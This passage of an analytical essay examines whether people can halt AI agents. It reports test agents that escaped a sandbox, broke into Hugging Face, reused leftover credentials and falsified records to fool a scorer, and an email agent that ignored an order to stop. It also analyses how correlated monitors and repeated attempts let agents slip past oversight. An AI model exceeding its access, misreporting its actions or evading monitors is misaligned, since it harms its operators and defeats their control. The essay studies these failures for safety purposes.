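Hugging Face had protected itself, but agents kept running at OpenAI for another week. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were safe.

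On July 19 a security tool flagged unusual activity on the package server. That day agents in a separate test, running on a different internal model, had found keys and code that earlier agents had left there. They had used them to regain administrator control. Agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. On July 20 OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed it had already revoked two of the credentials, and OpenAI and Hugging Face realized they were probably investigating the same attack.

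OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym runs and blocked the test from starting again. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family, but they later found another version and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI owned the model and the machines and had the legal right to act, yet it took nine days to find the last version. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this version was hiding, which supports the view that spread alone makes a system harder to stop.

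OpenAI staff are now supposed to pause a run if they receive a serious alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as Barkett and colleagues wanted. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert, much as railway drivers had to treat silence as a danger signal.

These changes matter more than OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, because the staff on call in June had an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary tests, models tried to break into systems outside the test less than a hundredth as often when they had the instructions and software that it uses in its products. If that holds up, an ordinary precaution that OpenAI already had would have prevented much of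 the trouble. The outside researchers did not check either claim.

### Were the agents resisting being stopped?

During the attack, agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. The evidence suggests they were trying to cheat on a test, not escape control. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' reasoning about falsifying records always concerned the automated scorer and never human overseers. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers, and says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

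This appears to be an attempt to avoid detection, and only by the scorer. But a false record could delay a shutdown if the people deciding whether to stop an agent relied on it. Shutdown resistance does not depend on motive, so an agent seeking only a passing grade could mislead those people as badly as one trying to stay on.

There is no sign that this happened in July. Nothing suggests that agents had hidden the activity that triggered the June 27 alert, and the staff who let the run continue knew roughly what the agents were doing. Wijk and colleagues warn that more skillful falsification would have been harder to detect. But they think such falsification is unlikely, because they would have expected to also find some attempts that were more skillful than the crude tests they saw but short of perfect deception.

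The July incident is also consistent with the view that AI repeats old failures, because OpenAI was not well prepared and did not order a stop in time. Its report mentions no agent interfering when it shut the runs down on July 20.

### Familiar failures, new ones and mixtures

A smaller case from February 2026 involved no organization. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had given an AI agent access to her email. It began deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop. By her account, she couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. A dropped or misread instruction could explain this, so it is weak evidence of a system protecting itself.

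In another case, an AI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, and the incident was disclosed only after a delay. Late disclosure keeps other organizations from checking their own systems, though it doesn't make the incident last longer. Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems within days, which probably helped OpenAI make the connection.

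Some stop controls also do not fully work. Researchers tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents and found that the controls for pausing, cancelling or timing out a run did not fully work in any of them. Five of the frameworks had an approval gate, and in all five, some actions could still go through while the agent was supposed to be waiting.

| Case | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
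|---|---|---|
| 47 incidents with agentic systems | A stop was available and nobody used it | Familiar |
| OpenAI, June 27 | Staff understood the alert and let the run continue | Familiar |
| Medicare portal | Disclosure came late | Familiar |
| Agent frameworks | Controls for pausing, cancelling or timing out did not hold back every action | Familiar |
| Yue's email | The agent carried on after an order to stop | Mixture |
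| OpenAI, July 7 | The company blocked one route and restarted; agents found another | Mixture |
| OpenAI, July 19 | Agents reused keys that earlier agents had left behind | Mixture |
| Hugging Face's investigation | Safeguards on commercial models blocked the defenders' work | New |
| Falsified records | Agents tried to mislead the scorer, with no known effect on the halt | New |

The fault in the framework result is in the software around the model, and it is not unique to AI agents. The A300 autopilot had the same sort of flaw, because a hard push on the controls did not disconnect it.

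Yue's case had an old cause and a new one. Like many operators before her, she was too far from the real off switch. The new cause was that her first attempt to stop the agent was a message the agent had to read and obey, unlike a press of the escalator's stop button, which the escalator does not have to interpret. People increasingly control agents by writing to them, so attempts to stop them this way can fail because of anything that affects how the agents read instructions, including the confusion that Google DeepMind's researchers found in their shutdown tests.

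The keys that agents reused on July 19 caused a problem similar to one worms have always caused, because deleting one copy of a worm does not remove what it has left elsewhere. In a less familiar development, a different model on a separate task found the leftover keys and worked out how to use them.

The restart on July 7 matters most for the second view. OpenAI treated the package server like any faulty machine: it found the defect, fixed it and switched the server back on. This is reasonable with passive automation such as a trading router, which does not search for ways around a fix. The rebuilt server came online early on July 6 and blocked several attempts to reach the internet that day, but agents got through a different gap less than two days later. Conficker's author had taken about a week to respond to the researchers' block on his worm's addresses.

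The agents were trying to reach the internet and nobody was trying to shut them down, so this was not shutdown resistance. But they found a way around a barrier that its makers had not foreseen and no person had written, which none of the worms and botnets had done. An agent with the same skill and a reason to avoid being stopped could use that skill against whatever was meant to stop it.

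## What a record of past accidents can and cannot predict

How often an agent will use its skill that way, and how often people will stop it anyway, are questions about probability, which people usually answer by counting how similar cases turned out. An insurer who wants to know how likely a driver is to crash looks at how often other drivers of the same age crash. The set of cases she counts is called the *reference class*.

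Any event belongs to many classes, and its estimated probability can depend on which class is used. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class in 1949, in a passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes. In Perez's data, for example, something stopped the system in 20 percent of all the AI incidents he analyzed but in 32 percent of those with agentic systems. *A Unifying Perspective* treats probabilities as things people construct, and denies that the choice of class is really a problem. But anyone who predicts an AI emergency from past cases still has to choose which cases to use and defend that choice. Well-known failures to stop machines are the obvious choice, but they have three faults.

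### What the record leaves out

Accident records miss most of the stops that prevented harm, and Perez concedes that this is true of his own data. Suppose people stopped the system in one out of five incidents in a catalog. If failures were 20 times as likely as successes to be recorded, the true success rate would be 83 percent. If they were 100 times as likely, it would be 96 percent. The catalog's figure is therefore of little use for estimating the true rate until somebody knows how many successful stops are missing.

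Some successful stops make the news, but usually because they were slow. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox. If OpenAI had stopped it in two minutes, the story might never have appeared.

Writers also choose cases because stopping failed, which would bias the record even if it were complete. A set of failures can show how halts go wrong, but not which features of those cases caused the failure. Knight's staff ignored 97 emails on the morning of the crash. They may have ignored just as many automated emails on mornings when nothing happened, and staff at firms that never had such an accident may have done the same. Only a comparison with successful halts could show how much the ignored emails mattered. The two Davis station accidents allow a rare comparison of this kind.

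Past incidents can help predict new ones when the record includes the uneventful cases. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) tested this on AI agents, partly with data from 950 runs of tasks with competing goals. The agents made 9,017 decisions, of which 270 were failures. A forecast that took account of earlier failures predicted new ones slightly better than the same forecast without them. The scoring rule penalizes a forecast more heavily the lower the probability it gave the actual outcome, and including the history of failures reduced the penalty by about 4 points per 1,000 decisions. A forecast based only on the average failure rate would have a penalty of about 135 points per 1,000 decisions. The test covered agents of the same kind doing the same kind of work, and it concerned their mistakes, not whether anyone could stop them.

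The remaining problem is that past accidents happened under different conditions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how often a harm would happen without language models, mostly from historical frequencies, and then estimates how much the models add. It acknowledges that this method doesn't carry over neatly to loss of control. That harm has no such baseline, because there is no historical rate at which machines planned their way around their operators.

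Accidents with passive machines are a reasonable reference class for what Gruetzemacher calls accidental loss of control. If a system deliberately undermines control, those accidents can show only how well the people involved are likely to perform.

*RiskLens* (2026), a study of people who used past incidents to assess new AI products, suggests a better use for selected cases. It found that an old incident helps only with an explanation of why the same failure could arise in the new setting. The user has to ask which circumstances allowed the failure, whether they are present now, and what would prevent a repeat. Knight's technicians lacked a firm rule on when to stop, and the OpenAI staff who let the test run continue in June seem to have lacked one too. This is decent evidence that Knight's failure can recur with AI, but it doesn't show how often.

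### Two arguments from old machines to new ones

Even without knowing how often attempts to stop machines fail, one can argue that if people fail to stop machines that don't resist, they will surely fail more often with machines that do.

The conclusion follows if a capable system has all the old obstacles to being stopped, adds some of its own, and has nothing that makes it easier to stop. But such a system can also understand a request to stop. The models that Biyani and colleagues tested agreed to stop about 98 percent of the time, whereas Knight's router could not have responded to a request. A well-designed agent might also report its own faults, which no escalator can do, and people may watch an AI agent more warily than an escalator. So the argument works for a system that resists being stopped and is otherwise like the old ones, but it does not establish how many systems will resist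 or how much their resistance will lower the odds of stopping them.

A strong argument on the other side is that software is easier to stop than a refinery, because it holds nothing hot or under pressure and its owner can restore it afterwards. A company that can rebuild an agent from saved copies of its model and code loses little from a needless stop, so its staff should be more willing to order one. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, adds that the people in charge need not outthink the agent. They can use a network rule to block the public internet without understanding the agent's plan, and checking whether a process is still running is much easier than doing the agent's task.

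Lu also explains the limits of this advantage. An agent may leave tasks running, and somebody could also set up a program to start a new task when the agent's regular signal stops. Railway drivers, by contrast, took silence as a reason to stop. Whoever shuts the agent down has to disable the waiting task first. Shutting down the agent also cannot take back information it has already sent to another organization.

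Restoring software is therefore easy as long as the agent has stayed on machines its owner controls and somebody has kept track of what it started. If it has moved beyond those machines, the obstacles that Colgan and colleagues describe, such as backup generators and slow courts, make software look more like the refinery.

The two arguments mostly concern different steps of a halt, so they conflict less than they appear to. A system that is easy to restore is easier to decide to stop and to shut down, while resistance makes it harder to notice the problem and to confirm that the activity has ceased.

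### An invented example

The numbers below are invented to show how the steps combine. Suppose that when an ordinary machine goes wrong, somebody notices in time with probability 0.9. Once somebody has noticed, the probability that somebody decides to stop the machine is 0.8. The probability that the stop is then carried out is 0.95, and the probability that the activity then ceases is 0.98. Multiplying the four gives 0.67, so people stop the machine in 67 percent of emergencies.

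Now suppose the organization trains its staff, reduces false alarms and settles who may order a stop. This raises the probability of noticing to 0.97 and of deciding to 0.95, so 86 percent of halts succeed.

A system that resists being stopped might hide its activity and leave copies running. Suppose this lowers the probability that people notice the problem and the probability that the activity ceases to 0.5 each, whether or not the organization has improved.

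| | Noticing | Deciding | Carrying out | Ceasing | Halts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine, before reform | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 67% |
| Ordinary machine, after reform | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 86% |
| Resisting system, before reform | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 19% |
| Resisting system, after reform | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 23% |

If half of all emergencies involve resistance, the reform raises the overall rate of successful halts from 43 to 54 percent, so the familiar repairs are well worth making even when resistance is common.

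Resistance also limits what those repairs can achieve. Even if the staff noticed every ordinary fault, always decided correctly and never botched a stop, they would halt only 25 percent of resisting systems and succeed in about 62 percent of emergencies overall. To do better, they would have to make it harder for systems to hide or find a way to shut down whatever a system had left running.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that better monitoring does nothing against a system that hides. If the reform also raised the probability of noticing such a system to 0.97, 44 percent of attempts to halt resisting systems would succeed, and 65 percent of all attempts. Changing this assumption affects the results almost as much as the entire reform does, so testing it would be more useful than refining the other figures.

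The example also shows how a good record can mislead. A company that has completed its reform, and none of whose systems have resisted, has a success rate of 86 percent. If three in ten of its emergencies later involve resistance, the rate falls to 67 percent, the same as before the reform. The company could not have predicted this drop from its earlier record.

### When two monitors miss the same thing

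Multiplying the four probabilities is valid because each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Treating figures from separate records as independent would be a mistake, because false logs can make people less likely both to notice a problem and to decide to stop the machine. The example assumed that resistance would not affect that decision, which is probably too optimistic.

The same mistake makes backup monitors look better than they are. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of dangerous actions. But the second factor should be the chance that the second monitor misses an action the first has missed. If that chance is 50 percent, they both miss 5 percent. If a system learns to satisfy both monitors with the same trick, the second misses whatever the first misses, and together they miss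 10 percent, the same as one monitor alone.

The 10 percent ceiling holds only while each monitor misses no more than 10 percent on its own. A system that gets better at fooling the monitors will raise that miss rate.

Repeated attempts can get past even independent monitors. Lu points out that an agent whose first approach fails can plan again and try another tool within the same test. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of slipping past both monitors, and getting caught only blocks that action, an agent that makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Stopping the agent when an alarm goes off therefore protects far better than just blocking the action.

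Monitors can share blind spots even if the agent learns nothing. Lu warns that supervisors may rely on the same incorrect information, so their agreement does not prove that an action is safe. Two AI monitors built on the same model are an obvious example. A monitor might also stay silent to protect the model it is watching, as in the peer-preservation experiments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about institutions, which may fail at the same time if many of them depend on the same models or infrastructure.

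The remedy is to use monitors that check for different things. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, only 17 percent of the responses that disobeyed a stop request on SWE-bench, and 29 percent on Terminal-Bench, formally refused or postponed it. Most of the others kept issuing commands. A monitor that checked for commands after a stop request would have caught these cases, which a search for refusals would have missed.

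### Evidence that would separate the three views

Some people expect AI to repeat old failures, some worry that it will resist being stopped, and some worry that it will spread. All of them expect some attempts to stop it to fail, but they disagree about what would make failure more likely. An experiment could test this by changing one condition at a time and counting the failures.

| View | What to change | Result that would support it |
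|---|---|---|
| AI repeats old failures | Whether staff have practised and know who may order a stop | Practised staff halt the agents sooner, and nearly every stop they order works |
| AI resists | Whether the agents can learn that a stop is coming while they have unfinished work | More halts fail when the agents know, even with practised staff |
| AI activity is spread out | How many machines, accounts and outside services the agents use | More work keeps running after the stop, even though no agent interfered |

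The three results are compatible, and the most useful finding would be their relative size.

A *stand-down drill* could provide this evidence. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes it as a test of whether an agent ordered to stop is really doing nothing and can no longer reach any systems. The article argues that organizations must run the drill with agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do. The July attack on Hugging Face strongly supports testing agents as a team, as do the laboratory results in which agents interfered with one another's shutdowns.

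In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a test of stop commands for internet providers. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a pending message to a supplier and a queued account update. Halfway through, the employee withdraws permission. Someone then independently checks whether the pending actions stopped, whether the agent's credentials still work, and whether tasks it delegated are still running.

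The check has to be independent because the software that carries out a stop may wrongly report success. Lu recommends a separate verifier, with criteria and records that neither the agents nor the shutdown software can alter. The verifier would check for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. In an emergency, it should run after the stop and never delay it.

An agent that recognizes a drill may behave better than usual. Staff may too, since they lose nothing by stopping a test and would feel little of the reluctance that delayed Knight's managers. Unannounced drills on systems that earn money would be a better test, though few companies are likely to volunteer. Many drills would also be needed. At 95 percent confidence, twenty drills without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 14 percent, and ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 drills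 without a failure.

### What people have tried so far

No organization appears to have published results from a stand-down drill with a group of live agents and an independent check. Most exercises so far have been discussions.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a simulated crisis in which participants advised the American president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own. This suggests that officials could lose time working out what they face before they order anything. In another simulated crisis, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, a participant remarked that there was "no plan, no manual." OpenAI also runs exercises, but a spokesperson said that teams "discuss and work through" scenarios in them, according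 to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. The same article mentions a startup that paused testing after a kill switch failed to stop an agent. It gives no details, so the case could support any of the three views.

The closest thing to a large test of stopping AI is the work by Biyani and colleagues, but it was not a drill. They tested one model at a time and blocked any commands it proposed. They also note that a model saying it will terminate does not establish that its process has ended. Their 98 percent figure measures only agreement to stop, and the remaining steps still need separate evidence.

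On October 16, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include drills, outside auditors and a check that shutdown mechanisms work before anyone restarts an agent after an incident. Companies should also confirm that their improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. The practices recommend having models from a different family cross-check key facts, a sensible precaution against shared blind spots. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should have shutdown policies for cases where a monitor fails or somebody tampers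 with it.

The agencies also ask companies to voluntarily report near misses, which are events that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. These reports would fill part of the gap in the record, but they would still omit routine stops, in which somebody saw an agent misbehaving and shut it down within a minute. Calculating a success rate requires counting those stops. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how organizations share information about AI incidents, which gives NIST an opportunity to include routine stops.

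A useful record of a stop could be short. It would give the times when the problem began, when somebody noticed it, when somebody ordered the stop and when the last activity ended, along with the number of agents involved and anything they did in response. These details would make the two and a half hours that OpenAI took in September much more informative. If two of those hours were spent noticing the problem, the remedy would be better monitoring. If they were spent deciding what to do, it would be clearer authority. If they were spent finding leftover processes, that would suggest the agent's activity had spread further than anyone knew.
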